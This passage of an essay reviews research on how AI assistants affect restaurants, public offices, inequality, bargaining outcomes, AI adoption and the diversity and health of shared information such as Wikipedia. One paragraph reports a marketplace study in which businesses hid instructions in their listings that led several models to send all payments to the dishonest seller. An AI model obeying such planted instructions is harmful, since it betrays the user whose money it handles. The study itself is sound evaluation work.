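- *Fees.* In Resy's *What Restaurant Operators Wish You Knew About Reservation Fraud*, one operator describes a new booking fee of $2.50 a person, meant to ensure that real people are booking. A table for four costs $10 to reserve, whoever books it.
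- *Bans with an official entrance.* Resy has banned bots outright, according to Faisal. But Resy has also launched reservations inside ChatGPT, so the platform now has a say in which companies' assistants can book.
- *The telephone.* Some owners are taking bookings by phone again, which costs staff time and excludes people who can't ring during opening hours. As Strauss found, assistants can ring too.

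New York's 2024 act, which was aimed at resellers, requires a third-party reservation site to have a written agreement with a restaurant before listing its tables (National Restaurant Association's *3rd party reservations unappetizing to customers*). An assistant that books a table for its own user may not count as listing it. Jackson (2026), in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*, raises the question for a newer set of apps.

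AI also weakens the remedies. When restaurants try to charge for a late cancellation, Barmann writes, some customers reply with multi-page, lawyerly emails demanding a refund. Suppose the charge is $25 and a manager who earns $30 an hour needs half an hour to answer each email. After two emails the restaurant has spent $30 to keep $25, and a charge that costs more to defend than it brings in won't deter people.

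Other companies have restricted assistants, though not always because of overload. According to a report in The Verge, summarised in *What websites blocking AI agents means for your work* (Owen, 2026), Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data, Delta Air Lines stops them from booking tickets, and JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab keep them out of customers' accounts for security reasons. Anti-bot tools also block some agents by accident. Users whose assistants fail have to do the task themselves, even if they sent only one request.

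### When the senders have a good reason to write

Some of the increase in submissions to institutions comes from people whom the effort used to keep out. There is some evidence of this from Freelancer.com, where applications per job rose by a factor of 2.2. Applications per worker rose by a factor of about 1.2 and workers per job by a factor of 1.8, so newcomers explain most of the growth. The share of applications from workers who had never been hired on the site rose from 13% to 21%. Cui and colleagues found that the site's tool improved weaker writers' letters most, which helps people such as programmers, who should not lose a job because their English is unpolished.

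However, language was a small part of what employers had been rewarding. Before ChatGPT, a clearly better score on the job-specific questions was worth about $27 to a worker, compared with about $7 for the general questions, which covered things such as correct English, a professional tone and relevant experience. The number of jobs also stayed roughly the same as newcomers joined the market, and an average application had less than half its earlier chance of success.

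The situation is different when everyone who deserves something can have it. Imagine a public office that turns down 10,000 benefit claims a year, 1,000 of them wrongly. Appealing takes a day of paperwork, so only 10% of the wrongly refused and 2% of the others appeal. The office receives 280 appeals and grants the 100 that are justified. Then assistants make appealing easy, and 70% of the wrongly refused appeal, along with 30% of the others. The office now receives 3,400 appeals, of which 700 are justified. The share of justified appeals has fallen from 36% to 21%, and staff may well complain about the quality. But if the office can decide them all, 600 more people a year get money they were owed. At an hour per appeal, the extra appeals take 3,120 hours, or about five hours for each of those people.

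If the office can still decide only 280 appeals and takes them in random order, about 58 of them will be justified. Fewer people will get their money than when appealing was hard. Whether the assistants have helped or harmed claimants therefore depends on whether the office can expand.

Public bodies often cannot limit how many submissions they receive. American federal agencies generally have 20 working days to answer a request for information, and they must consider the comments people send on proposed regulations. Narayanan's file includes both information requests and regulatory comments. An agency that reads comments for their arguments can group a thousand versions of the same point and answer it once, possibly with AI. But an elected official can no longer use the volume of letters to judge how strongly voters feel, because a person who cares a great deal and one who clicked a button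 now send the same letter.

The office in the example can also use the appeals to find its mistakes. If 400 of the 700 justified appeals concern the same misread form, correcting the form also helps people who never appealed. The number of appeals rises twelvefold whether or not the office expands, so the office has to record how many succeed and how long people wait to know which case it is in.

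## Do assistants widen or narrow inequality?

An assistant that writes appeals can help people who used to accept a wrong refusal, but only if they have one and it works well for them. In Chapter 15 of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel and colleagues describe three situations in which people miss out:

- *No access.* An assistant helps its users write better college applications or find benefits faster. People who can't pay for it spend more time getting the same things.
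- *Worse access.* Someone has the assistant, but theirs is slower, lacks some features or keeps misunderstanding their accent.
- *Access only to a harmful system.* In one example, police officers use an assistant that is worse at telling Black people apart, and they arrest the wrong person. The officers are the users, but the person under arrest suffers most.

People without an assistant can also benefit when others use one. If medical researchers use one to find a treatment, patients benefit even if they have never used an assistant.

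Gabriel and colleagues separate *direct* inaccessibility, where someone can't get the assistant, from *indirect* inaccessibility, where someone can't get the things an assistant provides access to. The eighty-year-old who phones the clinic may have both problems. The clinic can't give her an assistant, but it can reserve some appointments for callers.

Some disadvantages are easier to detect than others. A person whom the police arrest by mistake knows that something went wrong, but a job applicant whose assistant wrote a poor application can't tell whether the assistant or their own record led to their rejection, so they have no clear grounds for complaint.

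### When refusing stops being an option

People lose little by refusing a technology while they have other ways of doing the same thing. Gabriel and colleagues expect people to lose more by refusing assistants if governments and companies build them into services that people depend on. They point to India's Aadhaar identity system, which requires face, iris and fingerprint scans from people who claim government benefits, and to a US border app. Migrants who didn't use the app faced a higher bar for claiming asylum.

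People can lose access to a service without anyone intending it. Suppose a clinic spends $1,000 a week to staff a telephone line that takes 500 calls, or $2 a call. Once 450 of the callers have switched to assistants, each remaining call costs $20, and a manager with a tight budget closes the line. The last 50 callers can then no longer see a doctor without an assistant, although their own needs haven't changed.

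For some of them, the choice disappeared earlier, once other people's assistants were taking every appointment.

### The patients missing from the comparison

A checklist may include a fairness test that compares groups of the product's users. For example, if 3,000 of the clinic's 8,000 patients have the same personal assistant, the company that makes it might check whether older users get appointments within two weeks as often as younger ones.

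| | Under 65 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the assistant | 2,800 | 200 |
| Share of them seen within two weeks | 90% | 90% |
| Patients without it | 3,600 | 1,400 |
| Share of them seen within two weeks | 30% | 30% |
| **Share of all patients seen within two weeks** | **56%** | **38%** |

The company's test finds the same rate, 90%, for older and younger users. Across all patients, however, older people are 18 percentage points less likely to see a doctor in time, because few of them have the assistant. The company can't correct this by testing more users, since the people who do badly don't use the assistant.

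Developers can also miss an assistant's failures because some people stop using it and others adapt to it. If a voice assistant misunderstands 30 of 100 people with a regional accent and those 30 give up, a survey of the other 70 will find that it works well for that accent. In a 2021 study that Gabriel and colleagues cite, speakers of African American Vernacular English changed how they spoke so that voice assistants would understand them. The developer then sees the commands that worked but not the extra effort.

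Gabriel and colleagues recommend starting the design with the people who bear the most risk, instead of adjusting a finished product for them. That would help with accents and languages, but it would not give the clinic more appointments, so a better assistant for older patients would make some other people wait longer.

### Missing a gain and suffering a loss

Unequal access to assistants can make some people worse off or only leave them without a gain, and the difference matters for policy. If an assistant fills in tax forms and saves each user an hour, someone without it misses that gain but is no worse off than before.

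Suppose 100 patients want one of 20 early appointments. Without assistants, each has a 20% chance. If 30 patients get assistants that book all 20 appointments, their chance rises to 67% and everyone else's falls to zero. If all 100 then get equally good assistants, each patient's chance returns to 20%, even though together they have paid for 100 assistants.

For any person, let *b* be what their own assistant brings them and *r* what they lose because of other people's assistants. Their net gain is *b* − *r*. The gap between a richer person (H) and a poorer person (L) changes by

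(*b*ₕ − *b*ₗ) + (*r*ₗ − *r*ₕ)

Suppose the poorer person gains $300 a year from an assistant that gives advice they could not otherwise afford, while the richer person, who already has an accountant, gains $200. But the poorer person has a weaker assistant and loses $150 when bargaining with shops' agents, compared with $20 for the richer person. The poorer person ends up $150 better off and the richer one $180, so the gap between them grows by $30, even though the assistant's direct benefit was larger for the poorer person.

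Most evidence that AI reduces inequality concerns *b*, while the experiments on bargaining mainly concern *r*.

### A strong agent against a weak one

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents bargain over 50 real products across electronics, vehicles and real estate. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, the buyer's agent had a budget, and both saw the retail price. Nine models played both roles. To measure the effect of unequal bargaining strength, they paired DeepSeek-R1, one of the best bargainers, with weaker models and compared the results with those from DeepSeek-R1 bargaining against itself.

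| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

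Buyers with weak agents paid 1–2% more. Sellers with weak agents took in 9.5% less on average, and their profit fell by a larger percentage than their revenue. A trader who pays $80 for something and sells it for $90.50 instead of $100 makes $10.50 instead of $20. The side with the weaker agent could be a small shop or someone selling their car to a dealer, as well as a shopper.

The comparison rests on 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. Because the products include real estate, the most expensive items dominate the average payment.

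In the bargaining, buyers' agents with the largest budgets got discounts nearly 9 percentage points smaller than those with the smallest budgets, because they tended to accept the first price within budget. But agents were more likely to exceed a low budget than a high one. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the buyer's limit in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. A poorer user with a cheap agent might get a larger discount and still spend money they don't have.

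In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba held 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. When a stronger and a weaker model from the same company swapped the roles of buyer and seller, the division of the gains shifted by about 17 percentage points. Swapping models from different companies shifted it by 7–18 points. Alibaba's best Qwen model was the weakest seller against other companies' models, so a more capable model is not always a better bargainer.

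How patient the prompt told the agent to be accounted for 90% of the variation in the division that the experiment could explain. Specifying patience is free, but the best setting depended on the role and the model. Users who know the right setting could make up for a weaker model. A developer could also build it in for everyone, although any advantage over other agents disappears once they all have it.

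Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a whole market, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Customers' agents searched for a restaurant or contractor, asked questions and paid. Each customer's result was

(value of the order, if it met every requirement) − (price paid)

If the dishes a customer wants cost $20 on average, the right order is worth $40. A customer who pays $18 for it gains $22, and one who pays $18 for an order missing a dish loses $18. When the search results were perfect, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain. Qwen3-14b did badly, sometimes stopping before paying and sometimes buying far too much.

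In tests by Bansal and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download, did better than GPT-4o on restaurant orders, but it was easy to deceive. Some businesses invented awards or put hidden instructions in their descriptions. These tricks barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the hidden instructions often led GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b and a small Qwen model to send all the payments to the dishonest business. The results show how well each model serves its customer, but not how much one customer's agent takes from another, because the tests didn't pair strong agents with weak ones.

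The experiment also showed a possible source of inequality among businesses. All the models favoured the first offer they received, choosing it 60–100% of the time, and hardly ever chose the third. A small restaurant with better and cheaper food would still lose customers to a chain if its system answered more slowly than the chain's.

### Would the losing side notice?

Zhu and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues simulated their customers, so they had no real customers to question. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 Anthropic employees had Claude sell their real belongings to one another. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then bargained for a week without consulting them, with $100 to spend per person.

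Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and its 186 deals were worth just over $4,000. The participants didn't know which model represented them in each market.

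People with Opus agents completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large given an average price of about $20. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

Participants rated each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents scored 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results in the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result. If each preference were a coin toss, 17 or more would favor Opus about one time in six, so this is only weak evidence that people could tell the difference.

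Anthropic also showed them all four results, which ordinary users would not see. Someone who sells one bike for $38 never sees the $65 result. Ratings and complaints are therefore a poor way to find this kind of loss, while comparing prices for the same item made it easy to find.

Project Deal was a pilot with volunteers from one company, who traded with colleagues and may not have cared much about a few dollars. Anthropic assigned the models at random, so the pilot isolates the effect of the model but doesn't show whether richer people would have better agents. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to sales or prices, whereas patience had a large effect in the supply negotiations. This may be because patience changes how long an agent holds out, while a request to be tough may change only its tone.

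### How many agents a person can run

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) divides the differences between people into the availability, quality and quantity of their agents. It counts quantity separately because someone with a hundred agents has something closer to a workforce than to a better tool. Two of the paper's four authors, Iason Gabriel and Lewis Hammond, also helped write the earlier works on assistants and multi-agent risks, so the agreement among these works partly reflects one group's view.

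How much quantity matters depends on what the agents are doing. Suppose sellers quote prices spread evenly between $100 and $200, and a person sends one agent to each of *n* sellers. The lowest quote will on average be

100 + 100/(*n* + 1) dollars

The cost is $150 with one agent, $120 with four, $110 with nine and $101 with 99. Most of the saving comes from the first few agents, so a cheap plan with four agents would close much of the gap with a user who has 99.

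In a race, unlike a search, each extra agent can help about as much as the one before it. If 100 equally fast agents try to book one cancelled appointment, a person with ten of them has a 10% chance and a person with one has a 1% chance. Each agent that one person adds also lowers everyone else's chance. Cheap plans with a few agents therefore do more for people who are searching than for people who are competing. A clinic can remove the advantage of having more agents by allowing one request per patient.

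Sharp and colleagues add that several limited agents can sometimes do better than one advanced agent, though the benefit shrinks when the agents are very similar. They also expect people with few alternatives to depend more on their agents, and so to suffer more when an agent is poor or breaks down.

One proposed remedy is to guarantee everyone an adequate basic agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions another, certifying agents so that each deals only with others of similar ability. In *Project Deal*, that would have kept Haiku sellers away from Opus buyers. But it could also keep people with cheap agents out of the market where most of the buyers are, which might hurt them more than the bad bargains would.

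### Evidence that AI helps the less skilled most

Several workplace studies, however, suggest that assistants narrow inequality. Sharp and colleagues cite four, published between 2023 and 2026, in which AI raised the productivity of less experienced staff. At least two concerned software developers. The growing use of ChatGPT in low- and middle-income countries also supports a levelling effect, as does the writing tool on Freelancer.com, which improved weak writers' letters most.

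An assistant can narrow the productivity gap between workers by suggesting the answers that experienced staff would give. For example, if a less experienced worker goes from solving four customer questions an hour to six, and an experienced one goes from eight to nine, the experienced worker is now one and a half times as productive as the other, instead of twice.

Sharp and colleagues doubt that this effect will last as AI moves from tools to agents. If an agent can answer ten questions an hour without help, the difference between the two workers no longer matters, but the employer may need neither of them. The benefit then goes to whoever owns or rents the agent.

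Later research on jobs gives some reason for this doubt. Sharp and colleagues cite two 2025 studies which found that, in the occupations and firms most exposed to AI, hiring for junior roles had fallen while senior employment had held steady or grown, though analyses of the whole economy found relative stability. The productivity studies and the hiring studies can both be right, because a productivity study measures only people who have the job. If a company that used to hire ten juniors now hires seven, the seven may gain a great deal from AI, but the other three don't appear in the results.

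Skill can also increase what people get out of AI. A field experiment with entrepreneurs in Kenya, published in 2026, found uneven effects on business performance. Sharp and colleagues cite it as evidence that equal access can still bring unequal benefits, because people differ in how well they know their field and use the tool.

Outside work, assistants might narrow gaps by doing what only richer people could pay others to do, such as filling in benefits forms, comparing prices, or pointing out misleading offers. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues that agents could greatly reduce the power of online platforms over their users, but leaves open whether inequality between agents will be worse than existing inequalities. Having an assistant doesn't always help. When many AI agents shared the roads with people, the agents' users had the longer trips.

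### Who uses AI now

Microsoft (2026) estimates the share of working-age people who used a generative AI product in a given period, using anonymised data from its own products and adjusting for differences in devices and internet access. It compares the Global North, broadly the richer countries, with the Global South. The early 2026 figures come from Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), and the second-quarter figures come from a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

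| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

The gap in percentage points between the North and the South has widened in every period, but the ratio has hardly changed, because use has grown at about the same percentage rate in both. If that continued, the gap would keep widening until use in the North approached its limit, and then the South would start to catch up.

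Individual countries differ much more than the two averages do. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimated share of working-age adults who used generative AI was 64.3% in Singapore, 40.6% in South Korea and 33.0% in the United States, which ranked 21st. Estimates for Russia, Iran and parts of China are less certain, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

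Income explains part of the difference. Microsoft's 2025 *AI Diffusion Report* estimated that nearly four billion people lacked the basics for using AI, such as electricity and an internet connection. Language also matters. Countries such as Malawi and Laos, where people mostly speak languages with little digital text, had lower use even after Microsoft adjusted for income and internet access.

Anthropic's data on its Claude app show a steeper difference. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as the country's working-age population would predict, compared with 0.27 times for India and 0.2 times for Nigeria. According to Anthropic's *Economic Research*, a country with 1% higher income per person had about 0.7% higher use. If that relationship held exactly, a country ten times as rich would use Claude about five times as much per person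 (10^0.7 ≈ 5). Claude is only one product, and its users may differ from those of cheaper or free rivals.

Differences in use per person between US states were shrinking, and Anthropic (2026) estimated in January that they would disappear in two to five years if the trend continued. The same report found that people used Claude most often for work, but that coursework use was highest in the poorest countries and personal use was highest in rich ones. Students may therefore be among the first to benefit in poor countries.

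These figures count anyone who uses AI at all, so someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as someone running a dozen agents. The subscription a person has may matter more than whether they use AI. According to OpenAI's December 2026 totals, roughly one in twelve weekly ChatGPT users pays, and only paying users can have one of its dots.

Use also differs with the kind of work. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026), conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used 2.07 times as many tokens as those from the lowest-paid third. People doing the better-paid tasks exchanged 1.53 times as many messages with Claude, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much in each reply. Pay here means the pay of the occupation that usually does the task, so the user may earn much less. Some occupations don't fit the pattern. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as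 much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used a twentieth as many tokens.

Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 regular users and linked their answers to how they used Claude. Early-career workers gave the highest estimates of how much of their work AI could do and worried most about losing their jobs. People who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Respondents were disproportionately programmers and managers, and the survey could not reach people who had stopped using Claude or never started.

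### Measuring both effects in the same towns

Sharp and colleagues suggest tracking how many people use agents by income and region, how far free agents lag behind paid ones on the same tasks, and how agents of different strength perform when they compete. Companies already hold much of this information. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish the income range of their paying and free users, and a marketplace could publish the prices that agents running different models obtained for identical goods.

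None of this would measure what people without an assistant lose, but an experiment could. Researchers could give a capable assistant to randomly chosen residents of some towns and vary the share who get one from town to town. The table shows invented results for the average wait for a check-up, in weeks.

| | Nobody has an assistant | A quarter have one | Three quarters have one |
|---|---|---|---|
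| People with an assistant | – | 1.5 | 2 |
| People without one | 3 | 3.5 | 6 |

In the town where three quarters have an assistant, users wait four weeks less than non-users, so a study of that town alone would report a benefit of four weeks. Compared with people in the town that has no assistants, users wait one week less and non-users wait three weeks more. The average wait is three weeks in every town, so the assistants have only shifted waiting time from users to non-users.

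To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to run such a comparison on outcomes including wages, prices, benefits that people successfully claim and the time all this takes. They would have to record income beforehand, keep following people who give up their assistants, and include job seekers as well as workers. They would also need to give some people the free version and others the paid one, because a trial in which everyone gets the best model would leave out much of the inequality. Levelling would be the larger effect if poorer residents, with and without assistants, gained more on average than richer ones, after subtracting losses caused by other people's assistants.

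## Do assistants damage the information people share?

People with a strong assistant, a weak one or none at all look things up in many of the same encyclopedias, newspapers and forums. In Chapter 16 of their work, Gabriel and colleagues describe how assistants could damage these sources for everyone. Besides the persuasion of individual users, the chapter makes several claims about society as a whole:

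- *Degraded information.* As people let assistants write and publish for them, the web fills with plausible text of doubtful quality, and reliable sources become harder to find.
- *Homogenised information.* People who get their information from a few assistants come across a narrower range of facts and ideas.
- *A weaker knowledge commons.* The knowledge commons consists of freely shared sources, such as encyclopedias, forums and open data, that anyone can use and that need contributors. Spam and low-quality text could erode it.
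- *Epistemic fragmentation.* Assistants that adapt to their users' beliefs could give each person a different picture of the world, until people no longer share enough facts to argue about.

Homogenisation and fragmentation can happen together. A million people could get essays with the same structure and examples, each slanted towards what its reader already thinks.

The fragmentation claim is still a forecast. Its nearest precedent is social media. Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that, in recent studies, recommendation algorithms strongly influenced what people saw there but had no measurable effect on their political beliefs. Researchers have since measured parts of the other three claims.

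### Better stories that resemble one another

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had help.

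Access to five AI-generated ideas raised stories' ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness, which included whether the story could become a book, by 9.0%. The least creative writers, as measured by a word test, gained the most, while the most creative gained almost nothing. But the stories written with access to AI were also more alike. Access to one idea moved a story 0.87 points closer to its group's average on a scale from 0 to 100, which is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of the unaided stories' scores.

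Doshi and Hauser call this a social dilemma, or collective-action problem. A rater judging one story at a time sees that it is good, but the similarity between stories is visible only when someone compares them. Neither the writer nor the writer's assistant has a reason to do that.

The loss matters most when a group needs at least one member to find the right idea. Suppose ten research teams each have a 10% chance of guessing the cause of a disease, and an assistant's suggestion is right 15% of the time. If all ten teams take the same suggestion, the chance that any of them finds the cause is 15%, compared with about 65% if they make independent guesses (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Similarly, two firms that share a hiring algorithm can both overlook an applicant whom one of their recruiters would have spotted.

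### How the loss grows with adoption

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, measure the diversity of a set of answers as the average difference between two answers picked at random. If a share *x* of people submit an AI's answer and the rest write their own, then

diversity = (1 − *x*)² *D*ₕ + *x*² *D*ₐ + 2*x*(1 − *x*) *D*ₕₐ

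where *D*ₕ is the average difference between two human answers, *D*ₐ between two AI answers, and *D*ₕₐ between one of each. The weights are the chances of picking two human answers, two AI answers, or one of each.

If an AI answer differs from a human one as much as two human answers differ from each other (*D*ₕ = *D*ₕₐ = 100), and two AI answers differ by 36, the formula reduces to 100 − 64*x*². Average quality rises in a straight line, because each person who switches adds the same improvement.

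| Share of people who copy the AI's answer | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 100 | 105 | 112 | 124 | 136 | 148 |
| Diversity | 100 | 99 | 96 | 84 | 64 | 36 |

A company that tried its assistant on a tenth of the population would see better answers and a loss of less than 1% of the group's diversity. The last quarter of people to switch reduce that diversity seven times as much as the first quarter, although each person gains the same amount from switching.

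The 50% column matches an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, and the rest of the table is invented. The researchers asked people for creative hypotheses, such as why stars might be disappearing from the sky one by one. They offered each of three forms of AI help to about 50 people, who could accept or decline it. The table compares the results with those of people who worked alone.

| What the AI did | People who accepted | Diversity | Quality | Time spent |
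|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the answer, which the person submitted unchanged | 50% | 84% | 124% | 60% |
| Wrote a draft, which the person finished | 53% | 94% | 103% | 79% |
| Suggested ideas, from which the person wrote an answer | 67% | 105% | 95% | 88% |

Copying gave people the best answers in the least time, but it also reduced the diversity of the group's answers the most. With suggestions alone, the group's answers were slightly more varied than without AI, but no better. The samples are small, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

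In a larger part of the study, with about 2,250 participants and eight tasks, some groups had an AI that drew on five models and a range of invented personalities. This preserved more diversity in most settings. Nguyen and colleagues also predicted the diversity of a setting they had left out of their calculations, using human answers, the AI's own answers and data from other ways of working with an AI. The average error was about 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer could therefore estimate the loss of diversity before release, at least for tasks like these.

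### A dispute about the river of time

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang, Chai and colleagues, makes the broader claim that many different models converge on similar answers. In the paper's best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. The river metaphor appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers and the weaver in 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket (some answers contained several metaphors). In original data that Jiang and colleagues shared, the figures were 90.2% for the river and 3.3% for weaving. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore agree that the answers are concentrated, but describe them as one dominant idea followed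 by many rare ones. If the rare ideas already turn up under an ordinary request, a better-worded request may bring out more of them without retraining. In their tests, changing the prompt reliably raised diversity.

Their other objections concern the basis for comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so even pairs that expressed different ideas passed the threshold for "similar" in 20–32% of cases. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* passed it two to three times as often, so some effect remains. Of twelve topics, time also drew some of the least varied answers. Nobody had asked people for a metaphor about time, and many of them might also have said "a river."

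Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real. The experiments by Doshi and Hauser and by Nguyen and colleagues are better evidence because they include people working alone, and they found more sameness with AI. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reports that Moon, Green and Kushlev, who also had a human comparison, found that each human essay added two to eight times as much to the diversity of a collection as an essay by GPT-4.

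Outside the laboratory, Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 chess players who used AI analysis. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that the feedback improved individual players but made their openings more alike across the platform. Some openings are better than others, so part of this similarity may come from players learning the same good moves.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), which combines many experiments, finds that the size of the effect varies widely between studies and that output becomes more uniform only in some settings. The experiments show that assistants can make output more uniform in short tasks. The claim that assistants are narrowing published fiction or scientific research is an inference from those experiments.

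### Five per cent fewer visits to Wikipedia

An assistant that answers a question directly saves its user a visit to the page the answer came from. Google made AI Overviews, its AI-written summaries above search results, standard for US users in May 2024 but not in the European Union until early 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used this gap to measure the effect on Wikipedia traffic. It compared about 500,000 English articles with their German versions, since most German readers did not yet get the summaries.

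| Average monthly visits per article from search engines | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

Without the summaries, English visits should have fallen by about as much as German visits. But English visits fell to 84.3% of their earlier level and German visits to 89.2%. The ratio is 0.945, so the English articles had about 5.5% fewer visits than expected. The same calculation with French articles gives 4.8%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan put the loss at roughly 100 million visits a month.

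Most of the fall on English Wikipedia also happened on German Wikipedia, so looking only at the English edition would have made the summaries' effect seem about three times its measured size. The comparison still assumes that the two editions had no other reason to diverge. If Americans took up chatbots faster than Germans in 2024, for instance, the estimate includes some of the effect of chatbots. The estimate could also be too low for people who saw summaries, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed summaries for only some searches. Google disputes using visits from search engines as the measure (Southern 2026, *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*).

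Later figures are larger but harder to interpret. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. Pew Research Center notes that the foundation attributes this to generative AI and search summaries. The 8% figure has no comparison group like the German articles. The Signpost (2026), the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers, reports that in its 2026–27 plan the foundation aims to keep the fall in page views from Google below 10% by the end of December.

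Other sites have fared differently. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a two-week experiment with 1,000 users in which the summaries substantially reduced clicks on ordinary search results, by considerably more than the effect on Wikipedia. Another study they cite found that Reddit, a discussion site that the summaries often link to, got more comments and more commenters. In an earlier dispute over news aggregators, Spanish publishers lost visitors when Google News shut down there, which is a reason not to assume the worst. The comparison is limited, though, because summaries often don't send readers elsewhere for the full story, as an aggregator has to.

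### Do fewer readers mean fewer writers?

A reader who gets the right answer from an AI assistant without opening Wikipedia loses nothing immediately. The harm to shared information comes later, if fewer people correct articles and pay for the servers. The Wikimedia Foundation warned of this in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*.

The numbers don't yet show that AI has caused such a decline. *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026), an essay that a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board wrote with help from Claude, reports that new registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025. Much of that period was before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Henner blames a wider change in how younger people find information and writes that "AI is an accelerant, not the fire". Total edits rose by 37% over the same years, and he thinks the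 articles have never been better, but he worries that a smaller group is doing more of the work.

If registrations fell in proportion to visits, a 5% drop in visits would remove about 10,000 registrations a month. Monthly registrations have fallen by 115,000 since 2016, so on that assumption the measured effect of search summaries on readers, though real, would explain less than a tenth of the decline.

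The evidence for question sites is more direct, because it measures contributions and not only visits. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) estimated that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions in public, fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release. They measured this fall relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, where it was less useful.

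When someone asks a question in public, others can use the answer. Suppose a programmer needs 20 minutes to write a clear question for a forum and one minute to ask an assistant. The forum answer would later save 200 strangers five minutes each, or about 17 hours. The programmer sensibly chooses the assistant, which saves 19 minutes. The 17 hours are an externality that affects neither the programmer's choice nor the assistant's answer.

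The loss is smaller if the 200 strangers' assistants can also give them the answer. For old software they probably can, partly because they were trained on years of public answers. A program released next year may have no such answers, so an assistant would have to work from the manual or test the program. Assistants that can run code are increasingly able to do such testing, so a shortage of public answers might hurt them less than it would have hurt a chatbot in 2023. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan raise the possibility of a downward spiral, in which fewer visits lead to less new material and then to worse answers, but nobody has measured the full cycle.

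### Half the uploads and few of the listeners

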